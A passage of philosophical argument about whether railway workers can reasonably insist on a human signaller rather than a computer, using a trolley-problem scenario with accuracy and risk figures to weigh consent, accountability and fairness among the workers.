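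The hardest objection to relying on acceptance is that people can refuse a decision-maker for bad reasons. If the workers wouldn't accept a woman in the signal box, they would not be entitled to a man instead. So what they actually accept can't settle what the railway owes them. The railway has to ask what they could reasonably refuse, which again raises the question of whether anything is wrong with a machine deciding. The workers' claim to be able to question someone about the decision is stronger, because it doesn't depend on disliking computers. But the railway can meet much of that claim even with automatic points, by explaining the rule to the workers beforehand and naming a manager who must answer to them and their families afterwards.

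The surveys can't establish the claim either, because the people who answered them weren't on the tracks. The railway should ask the six workers, and show them the accuracy figures for the signaller and the computer side by side. If they then say they want the signaller, and she is as accurate as the computer, their wish seems a good enough reason to employ her, even if no philosopher could show that the computer would have wronged them.

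The question is harder if the signaller is less accurate than the computer. Suppose the six workers draw lots for their places each morning, and the computer picks the right track 95 times in 100 while the signaller does so 90 times. In a runaway, each worker's risk of dying is 20% with the computer and about 23% with the signaller. All six might knowingly accept the extra risk to have a person decide, as people accept risks for other things they care about. If only four accepted it, the railway would be raising the other two workers' risk of death to satisfy their colleagues, and those two would have the stronger complaint.
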